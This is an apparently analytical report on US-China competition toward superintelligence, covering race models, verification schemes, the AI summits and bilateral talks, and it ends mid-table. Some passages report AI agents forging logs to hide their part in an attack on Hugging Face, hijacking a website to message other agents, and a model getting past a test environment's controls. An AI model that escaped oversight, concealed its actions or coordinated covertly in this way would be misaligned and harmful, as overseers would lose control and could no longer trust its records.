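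The example so far assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. In reality it might, because two hurried projects could fail instead of one, and each would push the other to take less care. If p is 20 per cent with one racer and 30 per cent with two, a country that holds back alone gets −23.2 on average, while one that joins the race gets −27.9. Holding back is now better whatever the other country does, so neither needs to trust the other. With these payoffs, that holds as long as the second racer raises the risk from 20 per cent to just over 25 per cent or more. People who want the United States to race because China will race anyway are therefore assuming that an American race would add little to the danger.

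### Does it help to know how close the rival is?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.8 has an 80 per cent chance of success and a 20 per cent chance of disaster. A team gets 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" for a rival's success. At the maximum enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

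They calculated how much care the teams would take in equilibrium, when no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Greater enmity made a disaster more likely, and adding teams usually did too. More surprisingly, so did knowing more about the teams' abilities. Suppose two teams have maximum enmity, ability adds up to 2 points to a team's score, and dropping every precaution adds 1. Their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows anyone's ability, including its own. The risk is 33 per cent if each knows only its own ability, and 42 per cent if both know everything, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. With five teams and full information, the risk is 67 per cent.

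In that model, the slightest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allowed for luck in a race between two states to develop a dangerous military technology. They found that openness about abilities is more dangerous than secrecy if the states are bitter rivals and a small lead almost guarantees victory. If luck matters more, openness is safer, because states that discover they are far apart in ability compete less and close rivals gain less by cutting corners.

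Cold War history suggests that knowing how close a rival is can either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s the United States overestimated the Soviet missile force and hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. Better information might have slowed that race. But when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, it showed publicly how close the rivals were in space, and the American programme sped up.

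Openness is most dangerous if superintelligence brings a sudden, decisive advantage, as some people expect. If the two governments exchanged test results, for instance, they might learn that one was only a few months behind the other.

Haotian Ding (2026) argues in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that a safety warning can lead a rival to speed up. When a laboratory publishes proof that AI has a dangerous ability, the proof helps others defend themselves, but it also suggests that the laboratory has made progress. If dangerous findings are a strong enough sign of progress, a rival will sometimes speed up even though it fully believes the warning. Subsidizing reports can produce more warnings but also make each one more likely to speed up the rival. However, if a laboratory's only benefit from publishing is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, its voluntary warnings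 still make an accident less likely overall.

It is usually safer for rivals to know about each other's conduct than about each other's abilities. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. The danger depends on how far the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research. The paper compares racing at full speed with pacing, in which a leader that gets far enough ahead pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. At levels in between, either can be stable.

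Each firm can see when the other speeds up, so the prospect of setting off a race discourages cheating. But if firms can hide new models for a while before releasing them, one that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, and pacing becomes harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, a good agreement would let each country see whether the other was keeping its promises, while revealing as little as possible about how capable either country's best models were.

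### When a moratorium serves both countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) finds the same two games in a model of two equal countries racing to AGI. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma as long as the expected gain from rushing ahead of a cautious rival is greater than the harm both countries risk. Once the harm is greater, joint restraint is also stable.

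Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which the countries choose repeatedly between restraint and rushing until AGI arrives. Restraint is then easier to sustain while AGI seems far away, provided that steady development earns more in the meantime than rushing does. Waiting for clearer evidence of the danger could therefore make an agreement harder, because the countries would have fewer years of profits from steady development to lose by breaking it.

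Roussel and colleagues worked out how much a state would have to fear losing control before a moratorium served its own interest. In their model, a state that pauses takes every precaution, while a state that races has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, a figure they base on surveys of experts. They measure how bad a catastrophe is against the value of a safe victory, and find four possible situations:

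- **Preemption.** The states fear a catastrophe less than they fear losing, and both race.
- **Trust.** Each state pauses if it expects the other to. This is the stag hunt.
- **Safe Harmony.** Both states fear a catastrophe so much that they find it rational to pause.
- **Subversion.** The leading state pauses, but the one behind sees a chance to overtake it and races.

The table shows what their formulas imply for two equal states. A figure of 2 means that a catastrophe would have to be twice as bad as a safe victory is good. In the first two rows the loser gets nothing, and in the third it gets 30 per cent of the value of winning.

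| Assumptions | Pauses if the other does | Pauses whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser shares the benefits, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Uncertainty about how to build superintelligence helps because it makes cutting corners less likely to decide who wins. A government that expected a 15 per cent chance of human extinction would presumably consider extinction bad enough to exceed every figure in the table. Neither government has proposed a pause, which suggests that they think the risk is much lower or that the model leaves out something important.

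In these formulas, a state that "pauses" is still trying to build superintelligence. If both states pause, one of them still builds it, but safely. In the case in the table's first row, a state that pauses alone against an equal rival still has about an 18 per cent chance of winning. A state that stopped would have no chance, so the figures in the last column make a lone moratorium look more attractive than it would be. The model supports an agreement between two countries to develop superintelligence with extreme care better than it supports a moratorium.

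Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see the danger, but much of their evidence comes from open letters, American opinion polls and steps by Western governments, including the Biden order that Trump revoked. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

### What the models leave out

Several of these models assume that the United States and China see the danger the same way, which is the point most in doubt. Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same perception of the benefits and risks. Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of a catastrophe as an objective fact and leave differing beliefs for later work. Their results show what could follow if both countries recognize the danger, but they can't show that pursuing superintelligence leads them to recognize it.

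The models of states also treat each country as a single player, although both countries have several leading developers. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that if the market is large enough, firms will race even when they can expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster costs a firm only its future profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace themselves more readily if they also counted the harm to society.

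A government has more reason than a company to take that harm into account, but it would have to make its companies keep the agreement. The US government has interrupted Anthropic once, but it relies mainly on voluntary promises.

The two countries are also unequal, since the best Chinese models are some months behind and China has much less computing power. Suppose the winner takes all, there is little uncertainty, and the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states took equal care. The formulas from Roussel and colleagues then imply that the leader would pause, whatever the laggard did, once a catastrophe was about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The laggard would keep racing until that ratio reached about 3.6, even if the leader had paused.

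*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency in a simplified race, but the danger in that game was private, so the experiment can't show how players would treat a shared danger. Laggards aren't always reckless. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of risky technology races, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable won't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

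American policy doesn't fit the prediction that the country in the lead will pause more readily. Trump has treated the American lead as something to protect rather than as extra time to work on safety.

*The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain for unequal rivals in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. For superintelligence, the United States might offer China advanced medical AI or help with safety research. This could make restraint worthwhile for China even if it cared less about the danger, but it would be hard to combine with an American policy of keeping advanced technology from China.

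### What inspectors would have to check

In the worked example, verification could make each country more confident that the other was holding back, and it could reveal cheating early enough to deny the cheater the prize. Partly reliable monitoring may not be enough. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a model of rival firms, imperfect monitoring leads to a war of attrition, in which each firm carries on hoping the other will stop first.

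*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft agreement from MIRI. It would put the United States and China in charge of a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Each country could use its own intelligence services to verify the other's compliance, so neither would have to rely entirely on an international inspectorate.

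The draft limits the number of computing operations that developers may use to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- Below 10²², developers need no permission.

The ban starts at 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ that South Korea's law uses to single out powerful models. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴ and would have been illegal.

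To enforce these limits, governments would have to find the world's AI chips. They could trace sales, require owners to report their chips, look for unusual electricity use, inspect sites at short notice and encourage whistleblowers. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would check whether the chips there were running existing models or training new ones. They would need physical access at first, though tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this checking.

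Counting chips wouldn't be enough, because algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run small enough to escape monitoring could, in a little over four years, produce a model as capable as one trained today at the legal limit. The draft therefore also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

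Limits on research are probably the hardest part of an agreement to check, since a researcher can have an idea without using a data centre. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only permitted methods, because an unfamiliar algorithm could be a sign of secret research.

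Even perfect verification between the two countries wouldn't be enough. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the two countries stopped, another would probably catch up within a couple of years. The draft therefore calls for export controls and sanctions against countries that refuse to join, and allows members to disrupt projects working towards superintelligence.

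Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would have serious drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, useful technology would be delayed, and inspectors might learn secrets. Because existing chips would stay in place so that people could keep using current AI, a country could leave the agreement and quickly start racing. Scher and colleagues doubt that either government is frightened enough to accept the whole plan now, and propose starting with steps that build confidence.

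The worked example suggests why an agreement would be hard to start. A government that is only slightly worried about the risk needs near-certainty that its rival is complying, but is unlikely to tolerate intrusive inspections. A very frightened government would accept more inspections and need less certainty from them.

### The hydrogen bomb decision

In 1949, American leaders faced a choice between racing and mutual restraint. That August, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and American officials began to debate a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. In October, a committee of scientists chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer unanimously advised the Atomic Energy Commission against the programme.

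The eight scientists disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six wanted it to renounce the weapon unconditionally. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the decision to depend on the Soviet response, and proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon.

Fermi and Rabi proposed the cooperative solution to a stag hunt, in which each side holds back as long as the other does. They thought the United States could probably detect a foreign test from a distance, and could retaliate with its existing atomic bombs if the pledge failed. A Soviet violation would therefore have done limited damage, so the United States would have needed less trust in the Soviet promise.

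President Truman never made the offer. At a short meeting on 31 January 1950, he reportedly asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and decided to go ahead. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device the following year.

The models predict this if at least one side sees little danger in its own success. The hydrogen bomb endangered its makers mainly through war, not by escaping their control and pursuing goals of its own. American supporters of the programme thought that having the bomb would make the country safer.

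The Soviets may not have been open to restraint either. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness and carried on. If Sakharov was right, the pledge would have failed even if Truman had wanted it to succeed. But because nobody made the offer, the case can't show whether the two countries were in a prisoner's dilemma or in a stag hunt without enough trust.

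Joint restraint would be more attractive under a pledge on superintelligence than under the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed, because each country would have a reason to fear its own success. But a country that kept the pledge would find it harder to survive the other's cheating, because it might have nothing comparable to the American stock of atomic bombs to respond with.

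## What the summits from Bletchley to New Delhi committed both countries to

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four global AI summits, in Britain, South Korea, France and India. The United States and China both endorsed the main text of the first, which warned of catastrophic harm from AI. The next main text they both endorsed came from the fourth summit and omitted that warning. None of these texts is legally binding.

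| Text | United States | China | Wording on catastrophe or loss of control | What governments promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | Yes | Yes | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm"; "issues of control" | To study the risks together and make policy separately |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (May 2024) | Yes | No | "Severe risks" from models that "evade human oversight" | To work on common danger thresholds before the Paris summit |
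| Paris statement (February 2025) | No | Yes | None | To cooperate on access, openness and energy use |
| New Delhi Declaration (February 2026) | Yes | Yes | None | Nothing specific; they took note of voluntary schemes |

### How China came to Bletchley

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, held the first summit at Bletchley Park, and his government invited China. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, argued in September 2023 that Britain couldn't protect people from the risks of AI if it left out one of the leading countries in the field. Some fellow Conservative politicians objected, and Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to ask him to withdraw the invitation. Sunak replied a few days before the summit that a serious strategy for AI had to at least try to include all the leading AI powers.

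China therefore owed its invitation to its strength in AI. This supports part of the case that a shared goal helps safety agreements, since countries most need to talk to those that can build a dangerous technology.

On the first day, Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, shared a stage with the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The second day was mainly for a smaller group of "like-minded" countries. The Japan Times (2023) reported that China later said Wu had also attended a ministerial meeting that day, although nobody from China appeared in the group photograph and Britain, which hadn't listed China as a participant, declined to explain.

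### The wording on catastrophe

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union recognised particular dangers at the "frontier" of AI, meaning models at least as capable as the best then in existence. They named intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as two sources of substantial risk. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

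The word "unintentional" in the Bletchley Declaration matters because it covers accidents, which could hurt the country that built the system. Each government also knew that the other had accepted the wording. The declaration is therefore some evidence that they mutually recognized the risk, but it doesn't show how worried either was. It contains only what none of its 29 endorsers was willing to block. It doesn't mention superintelligence or human extinction, and it singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology, so a government could have endorsed it while thinking mainly of terrorists.

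In the declaration, the governments promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop "respective risk-based policies", which could differ with national circumstances. Neither Washington nor Beijing had to change anything it was doing. Agreements can range from a shared vocabulary to verified limits on development, and the declaration is at the shared-vocabulary end of that range.

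More practical work began the next day without China. The British chair's statement on *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, including the United States, along with the European Union and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but no Chinese companies. The participants backed cooperation between governments and developers on testing new models.

### Why China stayed out of the Seoul statement

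Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit in May 2024. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* explains that they used the Bletchley invitation list and again invited China only to the ministerial meeting. On the first day, the leaders of the ten countries from the Bletchley testing session met online with the European Union and adopted a joint declaration. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) reproduces it as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*.

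The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union went further than anyone had at Bletchley. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it had the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or by copying itself without explicit human approval. Two months earlier in Beijing, American and Chinese scientists had drawn red lines against similar behaviour. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which the risks would become severe, but didn't prohibit the behaviour itself. They hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit.

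The United States signed and China didn't. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes*, Chinese officials, academics and companies attended in person, and China took part in the safety discussions. The announcement doesn't say why China didn't sign, and China doesn't seem to have given a reason publicly.

Beijing probably did not dismiss the danger, because four months later its internet regulator published a framework that described AI copying itself and seeking power. China was also willing to talk to the Americans, as officials from the two countries had met in Geneva the week before.

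The institutions behind the statement may have been a bigger problem for China. The ministers wanted government AI safety institutes to write testing guidelines together. A day earlier, leaders had agreed at their own session to link those institutes without China, so China would have been endorsing work that others would lead. Beijing had made equality between countries a theme of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. It may also have disliked having foreign governments help decide when a Chinese model was too dangerous.

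*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes an expert survey and a public consultation on the subject, but the governments adopted no common thresholds in Paris.

### The companies' promises

The strongest promise at any of the four summits came from companies. On the first day in Seoul, 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory. The UK government presented its signature, and that of a developer from the United Arab Emirates, as a sign that the agreement reached beyond the West.

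Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework had to include thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", according to the text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*. The companies also agreed to explain how they chose the thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations and monitor how close their models were to the thresholds. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, quotes their commitment to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below the thresholds.

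Zhipu, a Chinese developer, and most of the leading American developers had therefore accepted in principle that there were systems they shouldn't build. No text that both governments endorsed contains anything similar. However, each company sets its own thresholds, and nobody can enforce the promise. The companies also promised to seek input from their home governments "as appropriate", but China didn't join the other governments' effort to define thresholds, so this part of the promise was weaker for Zhipu.

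Most signatories of the Seoul commitments published safety policies or similar documents. METR (2025), an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined nine new company policies in March 2025, bringing its total to twelve. IBM and Samsung had also issued documents of this kind. None of the twelve policies came from a Chinese company, so Zhipu seems to have missed the deadline. Zhipu also signed the Chinese industry alliance's commitments, but these set no risk thresholds. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, signed the Seoul commitments shortly before the Paris summit.

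Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their policies before the Seoul summit, so the summit did not prompt all twelve. It probably encouraged some of the other companies, which had promised a document by a fixed date and could expect someone to check whether it existed. Checking whether a company would stop development at its threshold is much harder, and a company under pressure could also move the threshold.

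### Paris and New Delhi

The AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 produced the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which about 60 countries signed. China signed it, as its ambassador in Seoul pointed out in a post quoted in The Korea Times' *Chinese envoy emphasizes AI cooperation following DeepSeek debate* (2025). The United States and Britain did not sign, according to Reuters.

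The Paris signatories wanted AI to be safe, open and ethical, and they praised the earlier summits' work on safety. Their new projects included an observatory to study AI's energy use, as The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports. But the signatories didn't mention catastrophic harm or loss of control, so China could sign without recognising any danger to humanity.

Washington gave no official explanation for refusing to sign the Paris statement, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025), but Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry". The British government, by contrast, thought the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also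 wanted "greater focus and urgency" on several topics because the technology was moving so fast. Refusing to sign is therefore poor evidence that a government took the dangers lightly, although Vance's speech suggests they weren't Washington's priority.

A year later in New Delhi, the United States and China both endorsed the final declaration, as Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports. The AI Impact Summit's official list of endorsers (2026) includes both among its 87 countries, along with the European Union and a UN development fund.

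In the New Delhi declaration, the United States and China agreed to very little that could constrain them. The words "safety", "risk" and "harm" don't appear in it, and "voluntary" appears ten times. The governments came closest to a warning when they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration. Its praise for "industry-led voluntary measures" probably made it easier for the Trump administration to bring the United States back as a signatory.

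### A scientific report without American backing

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a regular scientific review, the *International AI Safety Report*. Each country invited to the summit could nominate an expert to the report's advisory panel. In July 2025, the UK government's list of panel members still included Zeng Yi as China's nominee and a Commerce Department lawyer as the United States' nominee.

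The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) appeared in February 2026 and lists China, but not the United States, among the countries with representatives on its panel. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, confirmed that the US government had commented on drafts but declined to back the final version. It isn't clear whether Washington objected to the findings or was avoiding international bodies in general. The US had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before the report came out.

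Backing the report would have required very little of the US government, since the panel gives only technical feedback and neither the panel nor the report endorses any policy. If the government refused because it objected to the findings, that is a bad sign for more demanding agreements, because it wouldn't support even a description of the danger.

American companies stayed more involved than their government did. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 edition, but no Chinese developer is among the industry reviewers. China contributed through its government's nominee and through researchers, including Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who served as senior advisers.

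Beijing also benefits from supporting the report. China Daily, a state newspaper, emphasised that the report highlighted China's AI safety framework and the commitments of 17 Chinese companies.

### Separate testers and separate clubs

At Bletchley, the United States and Britain announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that study advanced models and test them for dangerous abilities. Japan, South Korea and Canada followed. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders who had met without China agreed to coordinate this work. The group, which included the European Union, was the same as at the Bletchley testing session, so the choice of whom to invite to that session shaped a lasting institution.

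China created a counterpart to the British and American institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. That month Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and in June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI continued testing models under its new name. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that it agreed in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, having made similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024.

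The network can learn something about Chinese systems without Chinese cooperation, because many of the best Chinese models are open. Britain's institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example. But outsiders can't test a model that a company hasn't released, and the most dangerous failures may happen inside the laboratory. In July 2026, the Chinese institute CAICT invited organisations around the world to pool their tests and benchmarks. This effort could lead to cooperation with the network or compete with it.

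China is also building a wider organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2025, where the organisers also released the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which included proposals on emergency response and safety tests. Xi promoted the organisation later that year at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies, where the United States skipped the leaders' session. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai.

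Chinese officials describe the organisation mainly as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation. The action plan shows that Beijing's agenda includes safety, but many of the countries that join will presumably want access to models and computing power more than limits on them.

The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026. At its second summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

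The two countries still meet at the United Nations. The first UN dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, was open to all 193 member states. The UN's scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs, reported there that methods for reliably controlling AI agents were falling behind the agents' abilities. An American adviser spoke about adoption and economic growth. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in 2027.

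### Why the warning disappeared

Companies talked much more about superintelligence at the end of this period than at the beginning. Between the Seoul and New Delhi summits, Safe Superintelligence, OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba all announced that they aimed to build it. Governments' joint warnings disappeared over the same period, which suggests that shared ambition is not enough to bring governments together.

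This doesn't show that ambition caused the change, because the hosts were also changing the agenda. South Korea added innovation and inclusivity in May 2024, before any of these announcements. French officials told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics in Paris, and India organised its summit around seven themes. The summits had also grown from 28 countries to 87, and many of the newcomers had other priorities. In the UN's consultation before its Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

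The change of president in Washington mattered too. The Biden administration endorsed the warnings of 2023 and 2024, while the Trump administration refused the Paris statement and then endorsed a text with no warning in it. China endorsed all three texts meant for a broad group of countries and stayed out of the one tied to institutions that excluded it, so it may care more about its place in an organisation than about how strongly a text warns of danger.

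The companies' ambitions may have weakened the warnings indirectly. Fortune described the New Delhi summit as big on investment, and Tanner and colleagues note that France has given AI executives a prominent place at its summits since the one in Paris. A government that hopes to attract new data centres at a summit has a reason to avoid discussing whether their owners might lose control of AI.

All four summits took place before the most serious incidents of 2026. Delegates in New Delhi didn't yet know about Anthropic's Mythos or the attack on Hugging Face, and both governments' warnings became more urgent after those events. The summits therefore can't show whether they made a joint commitment more likely.

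The summits count against the claim that recognising a danger soon leads to an agreement about it. Both governments accepted in November 2023 that AI could cause a catastrophe. Over the next 27 months, no summit produced a text that both endorsed and that required either to limit the danger. The format may be part of the reason. Most of the countries at these summits aren't close to building superintelligence, so they can't offer to hold back in return. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to bargain over its best models in front of more than 80 other governments.

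## Official talks between Washington and Beijing since 2023

The two governments can bargain more freely when they meet alone. Since November 2023 they have jointly affirmed that people should control the use of nuclear weapons, set up a dialogue on AI, and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. According to Washington, they have also agreed that people should take part in major military decisions. They have announced no limit on AI development.

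### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, and agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of AI. Officials held the first meeting in Geneva six months later.

According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a National Security Council official responsible for technology and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American delegation. Beijing instead gave the lead to its foreign ministry department for North America and Oceania, which handles relations with the United States.

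Each side also brought a complaint, the Americans about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions on their AI industry. Afterwards the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest.

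In August 2024, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Beijing. The Chinese press release pointed to a second round of AI talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. That round didn't take place before Biden left office, and the channel ended with his administration. Asia Society attributes the channel's end mainly to how it was staffed.

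The failure of the Geneva talks is therefore weak evidence about whether a shared pursuit of superintelligence helps or hinders agreement. The dispute over chips is more relevant, because the Biden administration had restricted chip exports partly out of fear that China would reach AGI first.

Biden and Xi met again in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a common red line, near the top of the scale from a shared vocabulary to verified limits on development. But each government already favoured the policy, as MacCarthy and Schonander point out, and neither can inspect the other's command system to check that it is complying. The pledge also covers only the decision to use the weapons. A president with a few minutes to respond to an apparent attack might still rely heavily on AI software that detects missiles or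 recommends a response.

Fairly simple software could start a nuclear war by mistake, so the United States and China would have had a reason to make this pledge even if nobody were trying to build superintelligence.

### The Beijing summit

Trump returned to office in January 2025. He and Xi agreed to a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, that October, but didn't set up a new dialogue on AI until the following year.

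Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists China's purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm sales, and two new boards for trade and investment, but it doesn't list anything on AI. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to gov.cn, the Chinese government's website.

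Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke publicly that month about talking to China, so Washington wasn't hiding the idea. But the White House evidently didn't consider the dialogue one of the summit's main achievements. Chinese officials, by contrast, repeatedly told the Americans it was important and saw it as a major result for the leaders' next summit, according to *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources.

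### The incidents before the talks

By the time officials began to plan the details, AI models had already broken out of tests. In late August, OpenAI and security researchers disclosed that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models had taken part in July's attack on Hugging Face and had tried to hide their activity by forging logs. Reuters then discovered that another group of OpenAI-based agents had hijacked a German website in the spring and used it to post messages for other agents. A Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had also got past the controls of a British test environment in August.

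American officials mainly wanted to discuss cyberattacks. According to Chen, they proposed cooperating to monitor attacks directed by AI, and suggested that laboratories in both countries should "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. They worried that a future Chinese model might match Anthropic's Mythos at finding and exploiting software flaws. They also wanted to raise the alleged copying of American models by Chinese companies, which was as much a commercial grievance as a security one.

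Chinese officials, by contrast, doubted whether the United States regulated its most advanced models well enough, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Chen. Around the same time, China's internet regulator warned publicly of "extreme AI loss of control risks", and a blog affiliated with state media argued that any limits on frontier AI should apply equally to both countries' models.

These positions overlap more than they may seem to. A Chinese official who fears that American AI agents will escape and an American official who fears Chinese cyberattacks would both want to know quickly where an attack came from. But each side wanted to influence what the other's laboratories did, and neither position implies that the government holding it would restrain its own companies.

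Unofficial contacts helped prepare the talks. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs a Track II dialogue on AI, sounded out Chinese counterparts on the American proposals. His role is better evidence of access to Washington than the scientists' joint statements are, though he was conveying the government's ideas to China rather than persuading Washington to adopt the scientists' ideas.

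At a G20 meeting in early September, China signed the Carolina Principles, an American-backed text that discourages new rules specifically for AI. The two governments had not yet agreed on any restraints on AI developers.

### The New York talks

Four days before the talks, Bessent told Axios that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Chen had described the planned meeting as the first of Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI. But Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes it mainly as a round of economic and trade talks, with one sentence on AI at the end.

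Bessent proposed a system for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security. He wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The negotiators didn't discuss chip export controls, and Beijing didn't immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

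The talks left out chips, as MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended for narrow talks. This probably made a quick result easier, since the leaders approved a channel within a week. It also meant that the officials weren't discussing the hardware that any limit on developing superintelligence would probably have to cover.

### One agreement in two texts

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account of the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's passage on AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its account in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The table compares the two accounts line by line.

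| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
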